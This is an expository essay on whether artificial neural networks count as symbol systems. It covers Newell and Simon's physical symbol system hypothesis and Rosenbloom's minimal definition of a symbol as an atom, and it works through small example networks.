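# Whether Neural Networks Are Symbol Systems

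## Symbols, symbol systems and neural networks

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a symbol system is a machine or a mind that works by storing symbols, joining them into larger expressions and changing those expressions one step at a time. The usual example is a computer program that solves equations or proves theorems in logic. An artificial neural network appears to work differently. Numbers pass along links between many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the links. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether a neural network is an alternative to a symbol system or an example of one.

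Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a symbol. If a symbol is merely an element that differs from other elements and contains no smaller ones, then the units of a network seem to be symbols, as Paul Rosenbloom concluded in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023). If a symbol must also stand for something, a single unit is a doubtful candidate, since nobody assigns a meaning to the units in the middle of a network. Some theorists also require symbols to combine the way words do, so that the same "dogs" can appear in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Whether a network has symbols of that sort is hard to settle without looking inside trained networks.

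The choice of definition matters because of a 1970s hypothesis that only symbol systems can be generally intelligent. McCoy (2026) points out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the strongest AI systems today are neural networks. Their success supports the hypothesis if neural networks are symbol systems, but is evidence against it if they are an alternative to symbol systems.

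### Newell and Simon's definition

The standard definition of a symbol system comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They called it a physical symbol system. The word "physical" indicates that such systems obey the laws of physics, so engineers can build them, and that the term "symbol" is not limited to the symbols humans use.

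In this definition, symbols are physical patterns, such as ink marks or voltages in a memory chip. They can be parts of an expression, also called a symbol structure, in which they are physically related, for example by being next to one another. At any moment the system holds a collection of expressions, and it has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. Newell and Simon described such a system as "a machine that produces through time an evolving collection of symbol structures".

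Newell and Simon's lecture uses the example of solving AX + B = CX + D. With numbers filled in, the equation might be 5X + 2 = 3X + 10. A program compares this expression with the target form, which has X alone on the left and a number on the right. The 3X on the right is unwanted, so the program subtracts 3X from both sides and gets 2X + 2 = 10. The 2 on the left is also unwanted, so it subtracts 2 from both sides and gets 2X = 8. Dividing by 2 gives X = 4. At each step the program makes a new expression by modifying a copy of an old one, and it can delete the old one when it is no longer needed. Newell and Simon contrasted this with a program that generates numbers and tests each in the equation, which they would not have called intelligent.

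Two further notions connect the marks to other things. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Suppose the algebra program uses the name LEFT for the left side of its equation, 5X + 2. LEFT designates 5X + 2 because the program can use the name to find that expression and change it. The object may also lie outside the machine. Designation in this sense is a matter of access and doesn't require the machine to understand anything.

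A system *interprets* an expression when the expression designates a process and the system can carry the process out. For example, a program can store, copy or edit the string "Subtract the X-term on the right from both sides" like any other, but the string is also an instruction, and a machine that can execute it interprets it. Ordinary computers do this when they fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and perform the operation.

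Newell and Simon dated the idea of a designating symbol to 1956 and the invention of list processing, a style of programming in which lists hold the memory addresses of other lists. They recalled colleagues asking them which list finally held the data. None did in the sense their colleagues meant, because the symbols designated further symbol structures. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) explained the practical reason for this design in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*: a computation cannot have everything it will need assembled in one place beforehand, so it must contain patterns that let it fetch structures from elsewhere in memory.

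Newell and Simon added several requirements that people often omit when they quote the definition. A symbol may designate any expression. Every process the machine can carry out must have an expression that designates it. The machine must be able to create any expression and modify it in arbitrary ways. Expressions must last until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and the machine must have room for an essentially unlimited number of them.

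The resulting definition is very permissive about symbols and rather demanding about systems. *Symbol Systems* (Anderson and Perlis, 2002) remarks that it would be difficult to name any physical entity that could not count as a symbol. It also recounts how Newell (1980) equated physical symbol systems with universal machines, which one can program to carry out any procedure that any computer could carry out. A pebble could therefore be a symbol, but only inside a system with the full powers of a general-purpose computer. Much of the later argument comes from people adopting one half of this definition without the other.

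### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

According to Newell and Simon's Physical Symbol System Hypothesis (PSSH), physical symbol systems have the "necessary and sufficient means" for what they called general intelligent action. The necessity claim is that anything generally intelligent will turn out, when we analyse it, to be a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that we can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it becomes generally intelligent. General intelligent action has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system behaves in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

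The sufficiency claim would be false if some symbol system could not be made intelligent at any size or with any program, but no one could be sure of having tried every program. The necessity claim is easier to refute, because a single generally intelligent system that is not a symbol system would be enough. Neural networks are a possible counterexample of this kind.

Newell and Simon insisted that the PSSH was an empirical generalisation, not a claim proved by logic, and they offered evidence for each half. For sufficiency they pointed to twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled operations, played games and handled some natural language. Chess programs at first merely made legal moves, but within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs performed at an expert level, and that programs that had to see, hear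 or move about in the real world were well short of human beings. Their evidence for sufficiency was therefore a trend, which they expected to continue, and a general argument from universality, that a symbol system can compute whatever any computer can.

The evidence for necessity came from people, the intelligent systems we know best. Psychologists had had some success in modelling human problem solving as symbol manipulation. The General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, took many of its mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on a problem. This is decent evidence about thinking that people can talk through, but much weaker evidence about recognising a face or catching a ball, and the hypothesis was supposed to cover all intelligence.

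Newell and Simon also cited what they called negative evidence, the absence of specific rival theories. They found that neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Both were so vague that one could easily interpret them in information-processing terms and absorb them into the symbol system hypothesis. Rosenbloom also absorbs a rival when he treats neural networks as symbol systems, though neural networks are a much more precise rival.

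The 1975 lecture did not include neural networks among the rivals, but Newell's 1980 paper did. In a passage that Rosenbloom quotes, Newell wrote that the advances of symbolic programs "far outstrip" those of other attempts to build intelligent mechanisms, including work on neural nets. This was a fair description of the field at the time. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) explains that networks needed an enormous amount of calculation for even simple pattern recognition, while symbolic programs could prove theorems and solve hard logic puzzles with relative ease.

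The argument that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence relied on the weakness of the alternatives. Rosenbloom, who had worked with Newell for years, accepts that neural networks now do better on many problems that call for intelligence, and that this could overturn the case for necessity altogether. He thinks the case for sufficiency has weakened too. A universal machine can always simulate arithmetic on probabilities or activations, but existing symbolic programs no longer support the claim that symbols are enough without numbers built in.

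### How a neural network computes

The simplest kind of network, the feedforward network, consists of units, or nodes, arranged in layers. Each node holds a number called its activation. Links run from the nodes of one layer to the nodes of the next, and each link has a number called its weight. Someone outside the network sets the activations of the input layer, and the network then computes the activations of each following layer in turn, ending with the output layer.

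Each node after the input layer does the same small job. It multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its link, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed function f:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Here the a's are the incoming activations and the w's are the weights. If three nodes with activations 1, 0.5 and 0 feed into a node over links with weights 0.6, −0.4 and 0.9, the total is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so this node's activation is 0.4. If the middle weight were −2, the total would be −0.4 and the activation 0. The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If f were linear, any stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

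Rosenbloom's example is a network that maps one word to another. It has six input nodes, two intermediate layers of three nodes each and six output nodes, with every node linked to every node in the next layer. The weights on these 45 links hold everything the network has learned about which word goes with which. A training procedure sets the weights, not a programmer. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time to make the outputs less wrong. The network contains no written instruction such as "subtract the X-term from both sides".

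In a distributed representation, a word corresponds to a pattern of activation over all six nodes, and each node takes part in the patterns of many words. Six nodes that can only be on or off allow 64 patterns, and graded activations allow far more, whereas reserving a node for each word would limit the network to six words. Similar words can also have similar patterns, so that what the network learns about one word carries over to similar words.

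The drawback is that the third node no longer means anything in particular on its own. It is on for some words and off for others, and there may be no ordinary concept that covers just the words for which it is on. On what Rosenbloom calls the traditional interpretation, the nodes are therefore less than symbols, and only patterns over many nodes are symbols. Rosenbloom instead treats each node as a symbol that happens not to stand for anything.

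A plain feedforward network does not meet all of Newell and Simon's requirements for a symbol system. Its activation patterns last only until a new input overwrites them, rather than until something deletes them, and its fixed set of nodes cannot hold an unlimited number of expressions. Other networks come closer. In one chapter, Newell and two colleagues listed the idealised neural nets of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts among the known ways of formulating a universal machine, along with Turing machines and digital computers. They also described the networks of the connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, as nonsymbolic architectures, and noted that people disputed whether every architecture must be symbolic. Rosenbloom co-wrote the chapter 34 years before he argued that networks are symbol systems.

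### Types and tokens

Symbols also need to be distinguished from their tokens. The algebra example, 5X + 2 = 3X + 10, has nine marks, counting 10 as one, but only seven different symbols, because X and + each occur twice. Each mark is a token of one of the seven symbols, which are called types. In a computer, on the account that Newell and colleagues gave, a memory address is a symbol, and each string of bits that spells out the address somewhere in memory is a token of it.

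Two tokens are usually taken to belong to the same type because they share a pattern, as two X's have the same shape. Rosenbloom points to another definition that requires no shared shape, in which a type is a set of tokens that the system treats as indistinct from one another and distinct from the tokens in every other set.

We can easily tell whether two tokens in a digital computer are of the same type, because its circuits treat every voltage as 0 or 1 and ignore small differences. This is harder in a neural network. Suppose a node has an activation of 0.4 for one input and 0 for the next. We might take the node as the type and each use of it as a token. Or we might take the whole pattern of activations across the layer as the type, but then we have to decide whether a pattern that differs only in the fourth decimal place is a token of the same type.

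### The positions

Five answers to the opening question have serious defenders, and each rests on a different view of what a symbol needs.

- Rosenbloom holds that a symbol need only be an atom distinct from other atoms, so a network is already a symbol system, of a hybrid kind that attaches numbers to its symbols.
- Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, in a paper of 1993 that Anderson and Perlis quote at length, count any pattern that denotes something as a symbol, and they presume that in a brain such patterns are arrangements of neurons.
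- Paul Smolensky holds that networks compute below the level of symbols, with many units together making up what a traditional symbol would represent.
- Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn hold that thought needs traditional symbols, which a network could provide only by serving as the machinery on which a symbol system runs.
- McCoy holds that trained networks implicitly build symbol structures inside their vectors, and reports that an equation for such a structure can replace the process that generates a network's representations while leaving its behaviour largely unchanged.

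## Rosenbloom's minimal definition of a symbol

Rosenbloom redefined the symbol to repair the PSSH. He kept the form of Newell and Simon's claim, that one kind of system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, but defined that kind of system more broadly. He did this because of two objections to the PSSH that he thinks nobody has answered.

### Two challenges to the PSSH

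By 2023 the hypothesis had drawn half a century of criticism, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson was one of its defenders. Nilsson (2007), in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, answered four kinds of critique, which Rosenbloom condenses roughly like this:

- Symbol systems have no body and no connection to the world. Nilsson replied that this misunderstands the PSSH, which already includes such connections.
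- Intelligence needs processing that is not symbolic, for instance on continuous quantities. Nilsson's answer was to add numbers and make the systems hybrid.
- Brains do not work the way computers do. Nilsson held that the brain is computational.
- Much behaviour that looks intelligent comes from mindless mechanisms. Nilsson held that mindless mechanisms yield only mindless behaviour.

Rosenbloom takes up only the critique about numbers from this list and adds the success of neural networks. Nilsson had little reason to include neural networks' success in 2007, because the great successes of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, came later.

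The need for numbers threatens the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. Now that the best programs calculate with probabilities or activations, only universality supports that claim, and the support is weak. Universality guarantees that a symbolic program for intelligence exists if any program does, but not that anyone could build it or that it would run in a reasonable time.

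The success of neural networks threatens the claim that intelligence requires symbol systems. Rosenbloom distinguishes neural networks from probabilistic graphical models, which store how likely various facts are and how they depend on one another. Graphical models have also succeeded where purely symbolic programs have not, but they consist of classical symbols with probabilities attached, so they are not a counterexample to the claim. Neural networks might be one, because they might contain no classical symbols at all.

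One could defend the PSSH by showing that neural networks contain traditional symbols or will need them. Rosenbloom instead changes the definition of a symbol because, he writes, the question of whether networks have or need traditional symbols "appears unresolvable, at least to me, without additional evidence". His new definition leaves that question open. Someone who wonders whether a network represents "dogs chase cats" by combining three separate symbols will be just as uncertain after accepting it.

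### Essential analysis

Rosenbloom calls his method essential analysis, and it has four steps. First, he strips a concept down to its essence by removing the often disputed elaborations that people usually build into its definition. He then treats these elaborations as options, which together form a space of variations on the concept. Next he fills the space with examples, and finally he draws out the implications. In the paper on symbols he mostly skips the examples for lack of room.

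The method is easier to follow when applied to intelligence. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, notes that one researcher has listed 71 definitions of the word. He reduces them to immediate intelligence, the product of a mind that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. This essence leaves out learning, language, feelings and self-awareness. Adding lifelong learning gives cumulative intelligence, and adding the rest of the list gives full-spectrum intelligence. People who disagreed about whether a chess program that never learns is intelligent can agree that it has (or approximates) immediate intelligence but lacks the other two kinds.

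In his research memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) explains that a minimal definition should go "beyond what many would find comfortable" to reach the essence of a term. He connects this method to his maxim of looking for similarities before considering differences. He also finds it a bit ironic that he disliked his first philosophy course for dwelling on the definitions of words like "ought", since he later redefined "computing", "architecture", "theory" and "symbol" himself. The memoir refers readers to his book *On Minds* (Rosenbloom, 2026) for more on "symbol".

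The weak point of essential analysis is the choice of what counts as essential. Rosenbloom quotes a dictionary that defines a symbol as something that represents something else. If we stripped down that definition, we would keep representation and make everything else optional, which is close to the reverse of what he does. He answers that he is defining symbols as they are used in computing, while the dictionary describes their use in the humanities and arts. That explains why he departs from the dictionary, but not why he departs from Newell and Simon, who were writing about computers and still made designation central.

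Rosenbloom may not think there is a fact about what counts as a symbol. In *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), he wrote that what one calls a symbol is "more a matter of definition than of science". If so, we should judge his definition by its usefulness, and above all by whether the hypotheses he builds on it are better than the PSSH.

### A symbol as an atom

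In computing, Rosenbloom proposes, the essence of a symbol is an atom that is indecomposable into other atoms and distinct from other atoms.

In the algebra program that solves 5X + 2 = 3X + 10, the expression 5X divides into the atoms 5 and X, so it is not an atom itself. X is two strokes of ink on paper, but the program has no symbols for strokes, so X doesn't divide into other atoms. The program's name for the left side of its equation, LEFT, is also a single atom if the program always handles it whole, even though a human reader sees four letters. An atom is therefore indivisible only relative to a particular system and the other atoms in it.

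Being distinct is the less demanding condition. In his paper on intelligence, Rosenbloom defines an object as "a distinct something", which need not be physical and may have parts. A car and a sentence are both objects in this sense. A symbol differs from other objects only in that it contains no smaller atoms.

Rosenbloom relates his atom to an older, more informal idea. In *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a symbol as a placeholder. Rosenbloom grants that the two words have different connotations but considers the ideas compatible. Unlike "atom", "placeholder" conveys that a place can exist before anything fills it. Lisp, the programming language in which researchers wrote much of symbolic AI, has a function that creates a new symbol different from every other symbol in the program. The new symbol stands for nothing at first, yet Lisp programmers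 still call it a symbol. A critic could reply that they create such symbols only to use them for something a moment later.

### What the definition leaves out

Newell and Simon's symbols were physical patterns that could form expressions and could designate objects or processes. Rosenbloom drops each of these features from the definition, for different reasons.

Newell and Simon stressed physicality to oppose the ideas that mind and matter are separate substances and that only humans can use symbols. Rosenbloom drops it from his definition because he thinks they won both arguments long ago.

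Rosenbloom drops patterns because comparing them is only one way to tell whether two symbols are the same. A pattern gives what logicians call an *intensional* definition, a rule for membership. Any mark with a certain shape is an X, just as any number divisible by two is even. His alternative identifies a symbol with its set of tokens, which makes the definition *extensional* because it lists the members. He doesn't insist on the extensional version, but he needs it to be available because the units of a neural network have no shapes to compare and are distinguished from their neighbours by location.

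Rosenbloom drops composition from the definition of a symbol because symbols differ in how freely they combine, and he wants to count even those that combine in only a few fixed ways.

Designation is the hardest requirement to drop. Rosenbloom concedes that something in a system must probably designate if the system is to mean anything or even operate, but he denies that every symbol must. Symbols then need not be interpretable either, since a system can interpret a symbol only if the symbol designates a process.

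This makes designation a requirement on the system as a whole rather than on each symbol, which seems reasonable. But Rosenbloom doesn't include this requirement in his definition of a symbol system either. He counts any system that includes even minimal symbols as a symbol system "of some sort", so a collection of atoms in which nothing stood for anything would qualify, even if it were useless.

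Rosenbloom also gives up the guarantee of universality. He acknowledges that once composition, designation and interpretation are optional, whether a given symbol system can compute everything a computer can depends on its details. Newell and Simon put few restrictions on what could be a symbol but set strict requirements for a symbol system, and Rosenbloom relaxes those requirements.

### The optional properties

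The features that Rosenbloom strips out return as options, which he arranges in a small tree. A symbol may have any of these properties or none:

- Composable: the symbol can join others in a larger expression. The algebra program can put X into 2X, and 2X into 2X = 8.
- Designating: the symbol stands for something else.
  - Procedurally, when that something is a process. The program might use the name SIMPLIFY for its routine for tidying up equations.
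  - Declaratively, when it is an object, which here means anything other than a process.
    - Internal to the system: LEFT stands for an expression in the program's own memory.
    - External to the system: the name "Allen" can stand for Allen Newell, a person outside the machine.
- Hybrid: the symbol has a number attached that affects how the system processes it. A speech recogniser might hold the words "two" and "too" with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and act on the likelier one.

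Procedural designation is slightly weaker than what Newell and Simon called interpretation, which also requires the ability to run the designated process. SIMPLIFY designates a routine even on a machine that cannot run it. A procedural symbol is also separate from the process it names. The instructions inside the SIMPLIFY routine may be symbols of any kind, including symbols that designate nothing.

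The number in a hybrid symbol also differs from a number stored as ordinary data. If a robot stores the fact that a box weighs 5 kilograms, the 5 is ordinary data. If it also stores a confidence of 0.9 in that fact, the 0.9 is quantitative metadata, because it affects how much the robot relies on the fact.

A classical symbol has every property on the tree except the number. A symbol with none of the properties is a bare atom, like the new Lisp symbol before anyone uses it. Most of the interesting cases are in between, and a single system can contain symbols of several kinds. For example, Rosenbloom reads a network's nodes as hybrid symbols, only some of which help stand for a word.

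### The Common Model of Cognition and Sigma

Rosenbloom's definition builds on two earlier projects on cognitive architectures that he helped to lead. A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes of a mind, as opposed to the knowledge and skills that the mind acquires.

The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to state what researchers agree on about cognitive architectures. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published it in 2017 as the "standard model of the mind", working from ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. In this model a symbol is a primitive element that can combine with others into structures. It need not designate anything. Symbols and structures also carry quantitative metadata, such as a probability or a measure of how often the system has used a memory.

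Rosenbloom has described the loss of designation in slightly different ways. In 2017 he wrote that the Common Model had backed off the classical requirements "at least for now" and was "glossing over" designation. In 2023 he described the same move as a step towards the essence of a symbol. The Common Model therefore supports the minimal definition less than it might seem to, because it originally left designation out as a postponement.

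The model's argument for built-in numbers is stronger and is based on speed. A human-like mind completes one cycle of perceiving, remembering and deciding in about 50 milliseconds. Suppose it has to choose the most relevant of 100 memories within one cycle by comparing numbers. A purely symbolic mind could do the arithmetic by manipulating symbols, because symbol systems are universal, but each manipulation would take a full cycle. With only two steps per memory, the choice would take 200 cycles, or about 10 seconds. A mind that must use statistics as fast as it uses symbols therefore needs numerical processing built into its architecture.

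This argument leaves universality intact, since universality does not depend on speed. It also does not exclude a purely symbolic machine at a lower level, since computer chips are symbol systems by Newell's standards and add numbers in billionths of a second. The argument applies only to the level at which a mind's own symbols change, about once every 50 milliseconds. Having numbers built in does not guarantee speed either. In 2017 Rosenbloom reported that Sigma, which has them, could not yet complete its cycles in 50 milliseconds on complex tasks, because its builders had not optimised it enough.

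Rosenbloom's minimal definition comes mostly from Sigma, his own architecture, which has been under development at the University of Southern California since 2008. Its primitive elements each have at least one number attached. For a classical symbol, the number is 1 when the symbol is present and 0 when it is absent. For a neural network unit, it is the unit's activation. Rosenbloom and two colleagues had extended Sigma in 2016 to run feedforward networks without a separate neural module, so he already had a working program in which symbols and network units were variants of the same thing.

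Sigma also gave him a better argument against requiring symbols to designate something. Its elements have no built-in meaning and get their meaning from how the rest of the system uses them. Rosenbloom thinks only this account makes sense for a system that learns. If learning can change what an element stands for, or leave it standing for nothing in particular, designation can hardly be what defines the element.

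But in 2017 he did not yet call all of these elements symbols. He normally reserved the word for elements that Sigma could use in arbitrary ways, and did not use it for those that belonged to an organisation such as an ordered vector. Because the activations of a network layer form such a vector, network units were, by his usage at the time, primitive elements but mostly not symbols. By 2023 he applied the word more broadly, though the relevant facts about networks had not changed.

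### The two new hypotheses

With hybrid symbols in hand, Rosenbloom states the Hybrid Symbol Systems Hypothesis (HSSH), his replacement for the PSSH:

> Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

The HSSH changes the PSSH's claims about both necessity and sufficiency, though only one phrase seems to be different. Newell and Simon could claim that *any* large enough physical symbol system was sufficient because all their systems were universal. But some hybrid symbol systems are very limited. A network with a dozen nodes, for example, will never be generally intelligent, whatever its weights. So Rosenbloom requires only that *some* hybrid symbol systems be sufficient. If the PSSH is right about sufficiency, the HSSH is too, at least for hybrid systems that are universal. The practical successes of programs that use numbers are also evidence for the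 HSSH, of a kind that the PSSH has lost.

The necessity half of the HSSH doesn't follow from the PSSH. A generally intelligent program that used only classical symbols, with no numbers to guide it, would fit the PSSH and refute the HSSH. But even that program becomes hybrid if presence and absence are treated as the numbers 1 and 0, as they are in Sigma. Rosenbloom's case for necessity rests on neural networks. If they are hybrid symbol systems, their successes count for the HSSH instead of against it, but a category broad enough to include them also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

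The Hybrid Cognitive Architectures Hypothesis (HCAH) makes the same claim about architectures:

> Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for cognitive architectures.

Rosenbloom considers this the more stringent claim. He states it separately because he thinks the corresponding claim about classical symbol systems is false. Such systems may be sufficient for intelligence in principle, given unlimited time, but by the 50-millisecond argument they are not sufficient for an architecture. He leaves open whether classical symbols are *necessary* for an architecture, since neural networks might be enough on their own.

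As evidence for the HCAH, Rosenbloom cites the successes of classical, neural and mixed architectures, and the fact that the Common Model is itself a hybrid symbol system. The Common Model is doubtful evidence, because it records agreement among researchers and Rosenbloom was one of the three who wrote it. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence by which the model's builders decided that the field was converging, though they allowed that the problem might be solvable even in the short term. Agreement among people who design hybrid architectures is some evidence that such architectures are useful, but hardly any evidence that a mind needs one.

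Rosenbloom acknowledges that both hypotheses may be flawed, because intelligence might depend on quantum effects that even hybrid systems cannot capture, as the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested. He notes that some researchers have already begun to work out what a quantum symbol system would be.

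## How a feedforward network is read as a hybrid symbol system

The necessity half of the HSSH depends on neural networks being hybrid symbol systems themselves. "Hybrid" usually describes a system that combines a symbolic program with a network that does the numerical work. Rosenbloom instead finds both symbols and numbers in every node and link of a network, and he argues this by examining one small network part by part.

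### The paired-associates network

In a paired-associates task, a standard memory test in psychology, people learn arbitrary pairs of words and then must answer each first word with its partner. Rosenbloom's word-mapping network, which has layers of 6, 3, 3 and 6 nodes, performs the same task. Outside the network, an encoding process turns a word into six numbers, which become the activations of the input nodes, and a decoding process turns the six output activations into a word. The code can be random or an embedding, which gives similar numbers to words with similar uses.

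Each input node is a symbol, because it contains no smaller atoms and its position in the row distinguishes it from the other five. Its activation is its metadata. The six nodes form the input vector, which is a symbol structure. The composition is limited, since the same nodes always appear in the same order.

The input vector designates a word, which in Rosenbloom's example is "Allen". He treats the word as a second structure with one place per letter. Each place designates a letter of the alphabet, and the whole word designates Allen Newell. The designation from vector to word is internal, while those from the word to the alphabet and to Newell are external.

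The six nodes are the same for every word, and only their activations differ between "Allen" and "Herbert", so the nodes alone couldn't designate one name rather than the other. Rosenbloom says that the whole structure designates, numbers included, and that his analysis depends on this. This is a bigger step than it seems, because changing the activations of an input vector can turn one word into another, whereas lowering a robot's confidence in a box's weight from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves it with a fact about the same box. The activations carry all the information about which word it is, so "metadata" is an odd name for them.

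He is also not quite consistent about whether individual input nodes designate. He writes that they "do not themselves designate", but in his summary of the network he lists declarative designation "at input nodes". He most likely means that the input layer designates as a whole.

The inner nodes are symbols too, again with activations as metadata, but each designates a process rather than an object. The process adds up the node's inputs and applies the nonlinear function to the total. Rosenbloom thinks the lack of a designated object fits the intuition that nothing inside a network has a fixed meaning.

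A link is a structure composed of two symbols, the nodes it connects, with its weight as metadata. It designates the process of multiplying the activation from the first node by that weight. In his 2017 account of Sigma, Rosenbloom had already described links as relations between pairs of units. He distinguished relations from orderings such as vectors, which arrange existing elements. A relation creates a new element for each combination, so two layers of three nodes yield nine links.

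The output nodes designate the same summing and transforming process as the inner nodes. They do not designate words, which Rosenbloom admits may be surprising. The six output activations have no meaning until the decoding process turns them into a word.

A node may merely take part in its process rather than *designate* it. By Rosenbloom's own rule, a procedural symbol names a process and isn't a piece of it. The algebra program can store the name SIMPLIFY in a list and run the routine later, or attach the name to a different routine. A network can do neither with its nodes. Rosenbloom's own software, Sigma, also suggests that the relation is weak. In *Toward a Neural-Symbolic Sigma*, Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun wrote a whole network layer as a single rule with a table of weights attached. Sigma's general machinery does the adding whenever it runs the rule, and the rule marks which nonlinear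 function to apply. No individual node points to a summing routine. The nodes designate the process only in the sense that Sigma always treats them this way.

### A five-node example

A network with two inputs (X1 and X2), two inner nodes (A and B) and one output (Y) is small enough to work through completely. Every node after the inputs uses a rectifier, the function that turns negative totals into 0. In this example, the encoding process gives "dog" the code (1.0, 0.5).

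| Part | Kind | Metadata | Designates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | two symbols | 1.0 and 0.5 | nothing singly | |
| X1 with X2 | structure (input vector) | both activations | the word "dog" | |
| X1 to A | structure (link) | weight 0.8 | multiplying by 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X2 to A | structure (link) | weight −0.4 | multiplying by −0.4 | −0.2 |
| A | symbol | activation 0.6 | adding, then rectifying | 0.6 |
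| X1 to B | structure (link) | weight −0.2 | multiplying by −0.2 | −0.2 |
| X2 to B | structure (link) | weight 1.0 | multiplying by 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | symbol | activation 0.3 | adding, then rectifying | 0.3 |
| A to Y | structure (link) | weight 0.5 | multiplying by 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B to Y | structure (link) | weight 1.0 | multiplying by 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Y | symbol | activation 0.6 | adding, then rectifying | 0.6 |

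If the decoding process pairs 0.6 with "bone", the network's response to "dog" is "bone". Before decoding, neither Y nor the number 0.6 has any connection to bones.

If "cat" instead has the code (0.5, 1.0), the total at A is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the total at B is −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9, and Y is 0.9, which the decoder might pair with "milk". The activations have changed, but every symbol, link and designated process is the same as before.

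The rectifier had no effect in either case, because no total was negative. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.1, however, the total at B is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which the rectifier changes to 0. A is 0.76 and Y is 0.38. Without the rectifier, Y would be 0.28.

The words in this example do not affect the calculation. If someone swapped the codes for "dog" and "cat", the network would do the same arithmetic and answer "dog" with "milk". Rosenbloom accepts this and calls the word epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the network's processing without affecting it. He quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn in support.

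### The usual reading of the same network

Most researchers who deny that nodes are symbols have in mind the account in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a distributed representation, a whole pattern of active units represents an item. Each active unit stands for a "microfeature" of that item, and the strength of a link stands for a "microinference" from one microfeature to another. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, called the activities of individual units subsymbols.

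On this account, the symbol for "dog" in the five-node network is the pattern (1.0, 0.5), and the 1.0 at X1 is only part of that symbol. On Rosenbloom's account, X1 is already a symbol, and the pattern is an expression made of symbols. Both accounts describe the same sums, and no one could choose between them by measuring the network.

Smolensky and Rosenbloom divide the network up differently, though. Smolensky's subsymbol is the number at a node, whereas Rosenbloom's symbol is the place that holds the number, so changing the input from "dog" to "cat" changes the subsymbols but not Rosenbloom's symbols. The accounts also differ over how much meaning a node has. Hinton and colleagues deny that a node is a symbol, but they take it to stand for some small feature of the world, and a link to mean roughly that one feature makes another likely. Rosenbloom counts a node as a symbol, but for him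 an inner node stands for no object and a link is just a multiplication.

Evidence from a trained network supports Rosenbloom's view of single nodes, but probably not his view of everything between input and output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They trained auxiliary networks to reproduce what its layers compute using a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Three chess players then rated each feature and neuron from 1 to 5 on how consistent the situations were in which it was active. Single neurons averaged 2.05, while the two kinds of extracted feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, a large gap, though from a small panel. One feature was active on exactly those squares that held an opposing knight. Another marked squares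 that the player's own bishop could reach, and was right 98.7% of the time.

Rosenbloom's scheme can accommodate this result. If an input vector can designate a word even though none of its nodes does, a pattern over inner nodes can designate a knight in the same way. Rosenbloom doesn't consider this possibility and assigns declarative designation only to the input, so his demonstration seems to understate how much a trained network designates.

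### Encoding, decoding and learning

The demonstration covers only the forward pass, the calculation from input activations to output activations. Rosenbloom leaves out encoding, decoding and learning. He thinks the analysis should extend to all three but that the simple case is enough to set a precedent.

Leaving out decoding matters because in many networks it hardly exists as a separate step. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess, and one version had 1,968 output nodes, one for each possible move. Each node's activation, after a final scaling, gave the probability of its move. A single output node in this network corresponds to an object and looks very much like Rosenbloom's standard hybrid symbol, a classical symbol with a probability attached. His claim that output nodes designate only a process applies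 to networks that spread their answers over all the output nodes.

Learning is a larger omission, since all of the network's knowledge is in its weights. Suppose the five-node network outputs 0.6 for "dog" when it should output 0.8, an error of 0.2. In the simplest version of gradient descent, each weight leading into Y changes by a small learning rate, say 0.1, times the error, times the activation carried by the link. The weight from A rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 to 0.512, and the weight from B rises to 1.006. The output for "dog" is then 0.609, a little closer to 0.8. In Rosenbloom's terms, learning has changed the metadata of two links, and with it the process each link designates. The link from A, for example, now designates multiplying by 0.512 instead of 0.5. When he calls these processes "fixed", he can only mean fixed between training steps.

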